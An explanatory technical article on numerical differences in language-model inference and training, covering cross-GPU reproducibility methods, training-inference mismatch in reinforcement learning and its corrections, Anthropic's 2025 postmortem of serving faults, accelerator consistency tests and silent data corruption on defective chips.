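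Higher precision usually keeps outputs the same across GPU types. Running everything in fp32 makes rounding errors so small that they rarely exceed a margin, but it takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which uses 34% less memory than full fp32 by storing most of the weights in bf16 and converting each matrix to fp32 just before using it. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME in all six A100 configurations, the same as in fp32. Fewer than 3.4% of its MATH500 answers diverged.

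It is less clear how much time LayerCast saves. Yuan and colleagues say that it loads weights almost as quickly as bf16. Cooper and colleagues disagree, because LayerCast writes a temporary fp32 copy of each matrix to the GPU's memory and the multiplication reads that copy. When a model generates text one token at a time, reading weights from memory takes most of the time, so the larger copy removes much of the saving. This objection seems right, since it follows from how LayerCast works.

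LayerCast also leaves the choice of kernel to NVIDIA's library, so different GPUs still add in different orders. Cooper and colleagues therefore built a replacement, ReproFuse, for the linear layers, the parts of the model that multiply by weight matrices. It reads the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 inside the processor, without writing a copy to memory. It also fixes three things that normally vary between GPUs:

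- The shape of the matrices alone determines the kernel settings, and the software never tunes them on the local machine.
- Ordinary multiply-and-add instructions do the arithmetic. An international standard specifies their result to the last bit, which is not true of tensor cores.
- When several cores share a sum, the kernel adds their partial results in a fixed order.

In all seven test cases, ReproFuse's linear layers produced bit-for-bit identical outputs on the A100, L40S and H100. ReproFuse ran whole models 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads half as much weight data. The same reasoning should apply to any chip that follows the standard, but the tests covered only these three NVIDIA GPUs.

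| Method | Same GPUs, different load | Different number of GPUs | Different type of GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 or LayerCast | usually the same text | usually the same text | usually the same text |
| Batch-invariant kernels | identical | can differ | can differ |
| Batch-invariant kernels with pairwise addition | identical | identical on 1, 2, 4 or 8 | no guarantee |
| ReproFuse | identical linear layers, for batches of up to 64 | not tested | identical linear layers on three types |

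ReproFuse's guarantee doesn't cover attention, normalization or the final choice of token, which still use the inference engine's own fp32 code. That code may differ between GPUs. Any remaining differences should be too small to change a token often, but as with LayerCast, only comparing the outputs can confirm this for a particular model and pair of GPUs.

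## Reinforcement learning that collapses when two programs compute the same model differently

Rounding differences too small to change a token can still ruin a training run, because training uses the probabilities themselves. In reinforcement learning for language models, an inference engine such as vLLM generates answers to problems, and a checker scores them. A separate training program then computes the probability of every token in the answers and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The inference engine receives the new weights, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is called a step, and a run can last for hundreds or thousands of steps.

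Both programs load the same weights, but their kernels differ, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Engineers call this the training-inference mismatch, and it can arise even when both programs run on identical chips.

### The ratio of the two probabilities

Let q be the probability that the inference engine gave a token when it wrote it, and p the probability that the training program gives the same token after the same text. The ratio

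r = p / q

is 1 if the programs agree. Suppose the training program puts a token's probability at 0.4 and the inference engine puts it at 0.01. Then r is 40, and the update treats the token as a common choice although the inference engine would write it only once in 100 attempts. With the two figures swapped, r is 0.025.

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) recorded the mismatch while training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The average difference was small, but for the most extreme tokens one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. In one example from the larger Qwen3-8B, the inference engine followed "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

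Small differences also multiply over a long answer. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, compared the two programs' probabilities for 512 answers, averaging about 5,600 tokens each, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The natural logarithms of an answer's two probabilities differed by 3.65 on average, so a typical answer was about 38 times as probable in the inference engine as in the training program.

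### How the mismatch misleads the update

Basic reinforcement learning assumes that the samples come from the same probabilities that it is adjusting. A simplified example shows what happens if they don't. Suppose a model has two possible next tokens, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training program puts the probability of A at 0.50. Leaving aside the learning rate, which scales every update, each A in the samples then raises A's logit by 0.50 and each B lowers it by 0.50. If the inference engine also writes A half of the time, the changes cancel out. If rounding makes it write A 52% of the time, the average change is

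0.52 × 0.50 − 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.02.

The update therefore moves A's probability towards 52%, but the gap reopens as soon as the inference engine loads the new weights.

Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. Let a token's gradient be the direction in which the weights must move to make the token more probable. At any point in an answer,

average update = average reward × average gradient + covariance of reward and gradient.

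The covariance carries the useful information, because it depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The other term, the drift, is zero when p and q agree. Most methods subtract the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem. This reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because halfway through a promising answer the expected reward is still above the group's average.

This also explains why a model can safely learn from text that a completely different model wrote. The mismatch is much larger in that case, but the training target does not change.

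Mixture-of-experts models are affected more. Each expert is a sub-network, and a router at each layer scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If the two experts closest to the cutoff score 0.301 and 0.300, a rounding error can swap their order, and the token then passes through different weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two programs' logits. In a model without experts, the differences were small enough for bf16 rounding to explain. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were just as small, but a minority were very large, and large differences were more common when the programs chose different experts at more layers.

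### Training with and without the mismatch

A badly chosen learning rate or a flawed reward can also make reinforcement learning collapse, so a collapse alone doesn't show that the mismatch caused it. Zhong and colleagues therefore built VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match those of their training program bit for bit. Both programs use the same model code and batch-invariant kernels. The researchers then trained models with VeXact and with vLLM on the same H100 GPUs, using the same data and learning method. They began with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update from each batch of answers.

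With vLLM, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its average reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on AIME 2024. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on AIME 2024. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts, was also much more stable with VeXact.

This is the strongest evidence that numerical differences alone can cause a collapse. However, VeXact also installs its own kernels in the training program, so the runs differed in slightly more than the mismatch. An experiment by Ke and colleagues largely removes this doubt. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with and without a compiler that merges several operations into one kernel. Training was stable when both the training program and the inference engine used the compiler, and when neither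 did. When only one of them used it, accuracy rose at first and then fell. Since each version of the training program worked with one version of the inference engine, neither caused the decline on its own.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, report a similar failure in Qwen3-4B-Base, which they trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems with one update per batch. Around step 300, its accuracy on test problems collapsed and the measured mismatch rose sharply. Too much repetition is unlikely to be the cause, because a run on a quarter of the problems collapsed somewhat later, even though it had repeated each problem more often by any given step.

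### Why clipping misses the problem

GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, often makes several updates from one batch. To limit how much these updates change the model, it divides each token's current probability by its probability before the updates began. Once this ratio leaves a set range around 1, the token stops contributing to further change in that direction. This is called clipping, and GRPO takes it from PPO, an older method.

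The old probability can come from either program. If the training program recomputes it, the quotient starts at exactly 1 however large the mismatch is, so clipping can't detect the mismatch. In a Qwen3-1.7B run of this kind in the VeXact study, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. The usual measure of how far the model had moved also used only the training program's probabilities, so it stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps and would not have warned an engineer of the first drop.

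Using the old probability recorded by the inference engine worked only a little better. The reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the VeXact run held at around 0.93. This change corrects the quotient's denominator, but the update still improves the training program's version of the model, and the improvement may not carry over to the inference engine. The researchers checked whether an update made tokens in above-average answers more probable and tokens in below-average answers less probable. In the first 10 steps of a run on school mathematics problems, the probability moved in the wrong direction for 17.3% of tokens, compared with none when using VeXact.

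VeXact also did better in repeats with other random seeds, another set of problems and a small Llama model. All these experiments used mathematics problems, so it is less clear how quickly the same mismatch would damage training on other tasks.

### fp16 instead of bf16

The coarse rounding of bf16 is an obvious possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. According to Ke and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that switching from bf16 to fp16 reduced the mismatch and made training more stable. But when Zhang and colleagues switched their own failing run to fp16, it collapsed much as before.

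These results may be compatible, because fp16 doesn't make the two programs identical and a smaller drift can still accumulate. Marek and Ryabinin tested this idea by adding noise to the inference engine's weights. With one correction method, training collapsed at roughly step 160 with the least noise, step 80 with more and step 20 with the most. Switching to fp16 could therefore let a short run finish but only delay the collapse of a long one. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only one setting, and nobody has shown that such a delay explains the difference between the results.

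### Making the programs agree in the places that matter

VeXact removes the mismatch completely, but its batch-invariant kernels cost speed. Ke and colleagues asked whether a partial match would be enough.

They looked at where each program rounds. A merged kernel can keep intermediate results in fp32 and round only at the end, while separate kernels may round to bf16 after every operation. For example, when computing 1.15 × 1.15 × 3 to three significant digits, a program that rounds after each multiplication gets 1.32 and then 3.96, while one that rounds only at the end gets 3.97.

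In the Qwen models, merging changed the rounding in three places: an activation function, a normalization step, and the rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes each token's position in the text. vLLM used merged kernels there by default and the training program did not, so Ke and colleagues made the training program keep fp32 intermediates too. They left the matrix multiplications and attention kernels unchanged.

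Changing only the RoPE calculation, and in some models the normalization that precedes it, prevented collapse in all four models that Ke and colleagues tested. All four collapsed without the change, which added only 0.9% to 2.0% to the training program's computing time. But in the three models where the researchers measured the average mismatch, it fell by only 22.1%, 3.4% and 8.9%, so the average mismatch is a poor guide to whether a run will fail. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of a model distort the updates more than errors in other parts, but they haven't tested this directly.

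More precision can increase the mismatch. Keeping fp32 intermediates only in the activation function raised it by about 11% in Qwen3-8B-Base. All four models belong to the Qwen family, so an engineer with a different model would have to find that model's rounding differences.

Replaying the routing is another partial remedy for mixture-of-experts models. The inference engine records which experts it chose for each token, and the training program uses the same ones. Ke and colleagues cite experiments in which this stabilised training. Replay prevents the sudden jumps that occur when the two programs choose different experts, but ordinary rounding differences remain. It can't help models without experts, several of which collapsed in the experiments above.

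### Smaller updates

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is mainly an optimization problem. When they cut the learning rate of their failing run to a tenth, the mismatch stayed low for much longer. If the mismatch were only random rounding noise, the size of the updates shouldn't affect it. The size of the gradient should also shrink as a model learns its task, but it had been rising before the collapse, which suggests that noise was starting to dominate the gradient. They hypothesize that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where the model is more sensitive to rounding.

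This explains why the mismatch can grow, but Ke and colleagues' results suggest the explanation is incomplete. They trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, at the original learning rate with identical arithmetic in both programs, and training remained stable. The data and some settings differed, but the simplest reading of the two studies is that the mismatch starts the problem and large updates amplify it.

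A low learning rate slows the whole run, so Zhang and colleagues tried to lower it only when necessary. Their warning sign is a sudden increase in the length of the model's answers, which went from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 in both models they tested. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the error in the average gradient is at most

C × T²,

where T is the answer length and C depends on the mismatch per token. Tripling the length therefore allows up to nine times the error.

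Their schedule halves the learning rate at a regular interval, set to 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs, until the rate reaches a tenth of its original value. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the jump came near step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, but halving every 250 steps only delayed it. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the jump came at step 90 and an interval of 160 steps worked best. With an interval of 204 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 declined. The schedule also stabilised the fp16 run. The factor of 1.8 comes from only two closely related models, and other models may need a different one.

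### Reweighting the samples

Importance sampling corrects the update by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio r. In the example with tokens A and B, it multiplies every A by 0.50/0.52 and every B by 0.50/0.48, and the average change returns to zero. But a token with a ratio of 40 would count 40 times and could dominate the batch. Yu and colleagues calculated error bounds for a trained mixture-of-experts model, and the bound with exact reweighting was more than twenty times the bound without reweighting.

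Truncated importance sampling therefore caps the weight, often at 2. Masked importance sampling ignores any token whose ratio is above the cap. Both bring back some of the drift. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, truncating each token's weight prevented the collapse. Most of the other versions, including masking, only delayed it, and those runs ended up worse than the uncorrected one. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests with artificial noise, truncation worked at the lowest noise level, but at the two higher levels it failed at roughly steps 180 and 40.

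Using VeXact as a reference, Zhong and colleagues found that truncation came close to mismatch-free training if the training program also discarded whole answers with a large accumulated mismatch. But this can discard useful answers, and an engineer without a mismatch-free run for comparison has little basis for choosing the cut-offs.

A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly. Suppose the odds of a token, p / (1 − p), are three times as high in the training program as in the inference engine. If p is 0.1, r is 2.8, and a cap of 2 applies. If p is 0.99, r is only 1.02, and the cap has no effect. Yu and colleagues found that disagreements measured in odds are about equally common for likely and unlikely tokens. They therefore use a cap of

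1 + λ(1 − p),

which gets tighter as p rises, with λ setting the overall strictness. Among the corrections they compared, this gave the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's own remedy, score centering, subtracts the average gradient under the inference engine's probabilities from every token's gradient. In the two-token example, the average was 0.02, so each A now raises A's logit by 0.48 and each B lowers it by 0.52. The average change is

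0.52 × 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.

No token receives an enormous weight, so the weights don't need a cap. But the method requires the inference engine's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which could take up 20 terabytes for one large batch. Storing probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens and estimating the rest worked equally well in the tests, and added less than 1% to the running time.

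The researchers compared corrections on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base over 800 steps, quantizing the inference engine to make the mismatch worse. When the engine computed in an 8-bit format, even uncorrected training was stable. When the engine also stored its attention cache in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% accuracy on the training problems and truncated importance sampling reached 51%. At the most severe level of quantization, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

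Uncorrected training didn't collapse with an 8-bit inference engine here, although a closely related model collapsed in the VeXact study without quantization. Answer length may partly explain the difference, since the VeXact runs allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens and Marek and Ryabinin used short ones. The software and data also differed, so an engineer can't judge whether a run is safe from the number format alone.

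### Samples from old weights

Large training systems often don't wait for the inference engine to finish. It keeps writing answers with old weights while the training program moves on, which adds a mismatch that has nothing to do with rounding. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by having the training program also compute the token's probability with the old weights, p_old:

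log(p / q) = log(p / p_old) + log(p_old / q).

The first term on the right comes from the change in the weights and the second from the difference in arithmetic. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles for 40 steps, once with an inference engine quantized to 8 bits and once with one whose weights were never updated. In the quantized run, the arithmetic term stayed at about 0.02 per token. In the other run, the weight term grew about a hundredfold, because each distorted update moved the model further from the weights that were producing its samples.

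The accuracy after 40 steps shows that the two problems need different corrections. The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with the ordinary, up-to-date inference engine.

| Correction | Quantized inference engine | Inference engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
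| Truncation and centering together | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering removes drift, but it still uses the inference engine's samples to measure which tokens led to rewards, and those samples become less relevant as the model changes. Truncated importance sampling partly corrects for this until too few samples carry most of the importance weight. In a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, that happened at step 11, and training then moved quickly away from the run with up-to-date model weights.

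Li and colleagues' result for PPO conflicts with Marek and Ryabinin's, in which PPO coped with old weights but collapsed under quantization. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the old probability that PPO uses for clipping. In their experiments, the training program computed this probability just before each batch, so the ratio of new to old probability left out all the change since the inference engine last received new weights.

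The arithmetic mismatch stayed steady in these runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw a sharp rise at around step 300. Li and colleagues stopped at step 40 to measure the effects before any collapse in the quantized run, so their runs may have ended too early to show a similar rise.

Li and colleagues' own method centres the arithmetic part and clips the part from old weights. It also sends new model weights to the inference engine when the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the importance weight is spread over the tokens, falls below half the batch. On Qwen3-0.6B with old weights, the method scored 31.7%, no better than truncation and centring together. It was more useful on Qwen3-1.7B, where sending new weights prevented collapses that clipping alone did not.

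## Compiler faults, undefined operations and defective chips

A rounding difference is within specification even when it ruins a training run, because each chip has computed to the precision its maker promised. But rounding can't explain every difference. The compiler may contain a bug, the program may use an operation whose result no standard defines, or the chip may be defective.

For a simple calculation, an engineer can work out where rounding ends. When a computer adds n numbers one at a time, the rounding error is at most about

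(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single step. For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1 in fp32, u is about 0.00000006 and the limit is about 0.06. If two chips' totals differ by 0.001, rounding may well be the reason. If they differ by 5, at least one of the chips has made a mistake.

Rounding mostly causes flips at small margins, but a faulty operation can discard a token that a language model was almost certain about.

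### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims to give users answers of the same quality on all three. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the cause was three separate faults that overlapped in time:

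| Fault | Models | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | from September 4 |
| Misconfigured TPU servers produced stray characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet) |
| A compiler bug on TPUs dropped likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus 3) |

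The routing error, which was not a hardware fault, sent some short requests to servers configured for a new version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers misrouted many more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had far more, because the system usually kept sending a user's messages to the same server.

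A change meant to speed up the TPU servers misconfigured them, so that they occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms did not have this problem. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an earlier notice that seems to describe the same fault, in which Anthropic says the problem affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours and came from an update to its inference software.

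### How the most probable token disappeared

The compiler bug was particularly hard to diagnose, because an earlier repair had hidden it for months.

Claude normally chooses each token by top-p sampling. The software ranks the possible tokens by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by probability. A Claude model is too large for one TPU, so the probabilities are spread over many chips, which must exchange data to rank them.

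In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, the setting for greedy decoding. Engineers added a workaround for this case.

They later traced the problem to mixed number formats. The models compute token probabilities in bf16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works most naturally in fp32. XLA, the compiler that translates programs into TPU instructions, can therefore save time by running some operations in fp32, and its default settings allow this. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed.

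In a simplified example of how a token can vanish this way, the most likely token has a probability of 0.501, which bf16 rounds to 0.5. If one operation finds the highest probability in fp32, it gets 0.501. If the next operation removes every token whose bf16 probability is below 0.501, it removes the most likely token too.

Anthropic concluded that the setting was working as intended, so this was not a compiler bug. Each operation was accurate to its own precision, but the program relied on both receiving the same number.

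On August 26, Anthropic released a rewrite of its sampling code that dealt with the mismatch. Its engineers believed they had removed the root cause, so they also took out the December workaround. Removing the workaround exposed the real bug, in an operation called approximate top-k.

Top-k finds the k most probable tokens, and the approximate version is faster but can make small mistakes. One method divides the vocabulary into groups and keeps only the best token in each. It never misses the most probable token, but it misses the second most probable if both are in the same group. Anthropic had accepted errors among the least probable tokens, which should hardly matter. On TPUs, however, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. This happened only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same code gave correct results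 on CPUs.

Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.90 and an unsuitable one has 0.02. If the software drops the correct token, it divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.10, so the unsuitable token's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.20.

Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A tester who sent prompts one at a time might never have triggered the bug.

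Anthropic confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5. It withdrew the new code from Opus 3 after users reported similar problems, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there. It then switched to exact top-k, which took much less compute than it once had, and moved some other operations to fp32. The correction can slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold are included, so Anthropic warned that a few users might need to adjust their settings.

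### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's usual checks did not catch the faults in time. It normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, speed measurements and spot checks by engineers, then releases it to a small "canary" group before everyone else.

One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray word appears halfway through a mathematical solution, the model can still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that scores only the answer records a success. The scores were also noisy, and a fault in a small share of requests barely changes the average score.

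A canary release works best when a fault is visible from the start. The routing error affected few requests for more than three weeks and grew only after an unrelated change. The compiler bug appeared only at particular batch sizes, which a small canary group may not produce. These are likely explanations for why the canary releases did not catch the faults, but Anthropic does not discuss the canary results in detail.

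Users did notice, but their reports were confusing because the faults had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the change in traffic that day. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures.

Anthropic has since built evaluations that are better at telling a working implementation from a broken one, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its production servers and to build better tools for investigating users' reports. Testing on production servers is probably the most important of these changes, because even a very sensitive test on a separate machine can't detect that requests are going to the wrong server.

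### Similar complaints with other causes

A few weeks later, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team tested each type of hardware and found slight performance problems on some older machines. A statistical model that related users' return rates to hardware, software version, time of day and other factors gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. This may be a case of hardware shift, but Tibo gives neither the size of the effect nor its cause.

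Codex also sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer, much like Claude on the misconfigured TPUs. In Codex, the cause was a software bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format. Tibo estimates that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. An engineer could not have told from the stray characters alone whether the cause was a misconfigured TPU or a sampling bug.

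Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces another wave of complaints about Claude Code in 2026 to three causes unrelated to hardware: a change in how much the model reasoned by default, a caching change that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction meant to make answers less wordy. Anthropic immediately confirmed that the software running the models was unaffected.

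### The same models on five makers' chips

These investigations all began with users' complaints. *Mind the Gap*, the November 2025 comparison of accelerators from different makers, searched for faults systematically. The researchers collected about 4,000 real models with different designs and recorded the operations each one performed. They then built 100,000 new models by joining random pieces of the real ones until each had about 1,000 operations, and replaced some operations with similar ones. When the output of one piece was the wrong size for the next, the software cut the excess numbers or added constants to make up the shortfall.

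Every model received the same random inputs on all five platforms. Two outputs a and b counted as equal if every number in them satisfied

|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|.

For a value of 1, this allows a difference of 0.0006, which is far more than a single fp32 rounding error. NVIDIA's H200 served as the baseline:

| Platform | Operations the chip can accelerate | Models whose output differed from NVIDIA's | Models that failed to compile |
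|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 488 | baseline | 29 |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 0.2% | 28 |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 0.4% | 87 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 5.1% | 1,529 |
| Mac M4 Pro | 332 | 14.1% | 1,722 |

The percentages are shares of the 87,840 models that ran on every platform. The last column covers a separate test with TorchDynamo, a newer compiler in the software library PyTorch, on the 77,291 models whose outputs had been consistent on every platform. The other 10,549 models, or 12%, had inconsistent outputs. But 14.1% on the Mac alone would be about 12,400 models, so the two figures can't both be right. The overall share of models with inconsistent outputs is either 12% or at least 14%.

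Faulty operations caused many of the differences. The study found 13 on the Huawei chip and 11 on the Mac. The Mac's padding operation, which adds elements around a list of numbers, overwrote existing elements with corrupted data once the padding passed a certain size, such as 65,536. Every model has about 1,000 operations, so a few faulty ones can affect thousands of models. The 14.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that 14.1% of the Mac's operations are unreliable.

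Other differences arose because the models contained undefined operations, which have no correct result to compare with. When a program divides a positive integer by zero, the NVIDIA chip returns 4,294,967,295, the Mac returns 0, and the AMD chip returns one more than the number being divided. When a program converts infinity to a 64-bit integer, the NVIDIA chip returns the largest integer that fits, while the AMD chip returns −4,294,967,296.

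Such a number can affect the rest of the program. Suppose a program turns the result of a division into a position in a list of 100 items and moves any position outside the list to the nearest end. If the division gives infinity, the NVIDIA chip selects the last item and the AMD chip selects the first. The mistake is in the program, not in either chip, and the program may run for years on one of them before anyone notices it.

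Platforms also differ in how they treat NaN ("not a number"), the value that marks an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. Ideally, NaN carries through to the output, where an engineer can see it. The study found that on the Mac, a common operation for rearranging data could silently turn NaN into zero, and that on the AMD chip, a normalization step seemed to replace it with values estimated from nearby data. The model then produces an ordinary-looking answer that doesn't warn the engineer of the failed calculation.

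Platforms also differ in how they respond when a program tries to read beyond the end of its data. NVIDIA's and Intel's software usually stopped with an error that identified the operation responsible. AMD's software reported about 1,700 fewer of these errors, and many models that should have failed finished with plausible outputs. Moving a model from AMD to NVIDIA could therefore make it crash because of a mistake it already contained.

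Scheduling caused some of the variation. One operation that puts values back into a larger grid gave identical results in 10,000 runs on the NVIDIA chip, even when several values had the same destination. On the AMD chip it gave three different results, presumably because the last value written replaces the others and the order of writing varies.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a working model will fail. The researchers built their models by joining the pieces at random and fed them random numbers, so divisions by zero and other unusual cases occurred far more often than they would in a carefully designed model. The study is more useful as a list of operations to check before moving to another maker's chips. Compilation is also worth checking, because on the Mac and Huawei platforms it changed the output of about 1.1% of models, often by a large amount.

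### Single chips that compute wrongly

Every H200 should handle division by zero the same way. But a defective chip produces different results even from other chips of the same model, and it may do so without reporting an error. Engineers call these unreported errors silent data corruption.

Google and Facebook (now Meta) both described the problem in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that some processor cores at Google, called "mercurial cores", occasionally miscalculate because of minor manufacturing defects but otherwise appear to work. Both companies found a few such cores per several thousand machines. According to Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*, the errors appeared on individual cores long after installation, and the manufacturers' tests had not detected them. *Cores that don't count* called for better ways to find and isolate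 such cores, and for software that tolerates their errors.

Those findings concerned ordinary processors, but the accelerators that train language models have the same problem. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days, and Google estimated that an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta could count only the errors that someone noticed.

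### Training on machines known to be defective

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn after they failed its tests, and paired each with a healthy one. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, and confirmed that all the healthy machines produced exactly the same numbers, so any difference on a defective machine came from the defect, not from rounding.

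In one experiment, the researchers compared the two machines after every main block of the model and replaced the wrong values with the right ones, so errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors. On the worst, 2.9% of the numbers from one type of calculation were wrong, while on three others the rate was always below one in a billion. The errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large.

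Most of these errors had little effect on any single update. The total error in a gradient was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's overall size. When the researchers let the errors accumulate, the training loss looked the same on the defective and healthy machines, but their weights gradually diverged. One machine produced no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights drifted quickly. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most of the machines even though their error rates differed enormously, so Ma and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the first small disturbance.

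The weights can differ a great deal without making the model worse. When Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers also differed no more than if the same training data had been used in a different order.

In the exception, one machine's loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine. Random guesses would have scored higher, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. Two other machines had similar jumps on the same task, but earlier in the run, and their models recovered.

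In these experiments the defective machine did all of the training, which exaggerates the effect compared with a run on thousands of machines. But the runs were short, and a longer run gives a defect more chances to cause an error at a harmful point in training.

### Finding the faulty machine

The cloud company tests its machines with heavy workloads when it installs them and again whenever a customer returns one. One test is a short training run whose correct results the company already knows, so any deviation reveals a fault. Machines used for a long training run therefore go months without being tested, and some of the 15 machines had passed at first and begun to fail only after use.

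Checks during training could close this gap. If a program multiplies matrices A and B to get C, the column sums of C should equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. In symbols, where **1** is a row of ones,

**1**C = (**1**A)B.

Computing the right-hand side takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. But rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so a check strict enough to catch small errors also raises false alarms. Ma and colleagues tried this kind of check and found it unreliable. They think repeating some of the work may be the best solution. For example, a spare machine could recompute a different machine's share at every step and compare the gradients.

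Xia, Xu and colleagues (*TrainSDC*, 2026) deliberately flipped bits while training two small language models to find out which errors matter most. The most lasting damage came from errors in queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. These errors changed the loss only slightly when they occurred. Errors in several other parts of the model caused larger jumps in the loss, but training gradually corrected them. Monitoring the loss can therefore miss errors that are more harmful than the ones it catches.

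For gradients, the damage depended less on where the error occurred than on how large the number was. A bf16 number has eight bits for its exponent. If bit j of the exponent changes from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of

2^(2^j),

and if the bit changes from 1 to 0, the number shrinks by the same factor. Take a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000001. Its exponent has a 0 at bit 4, so an error there makes it 65,536 times as large, or 0.0625. If the training program had first multiplied all the gradients by 65,536, this bit would have been a 1, and the same error would have made the number almost vanish. Losing one small gradient does little harm, whereas a huge one can distort the whole update.

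Xia and colleagues therefore scale the gradients up. They also compute the queries and keys twice, and compare the size of the other values across machines. On two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, these measures kept training close to an error-free run and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe a simpler remedy in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Their program repeats the most recent training step when it detects signs of a harmful weight update. This worked well on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

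Both methods detect an error only if it does not recur when the calculation runs again. A defective chip might make the same mistake twice, so that the two results agree and the check misses the error. Repeating the calculation on a different machine avoids this but requires more resources.

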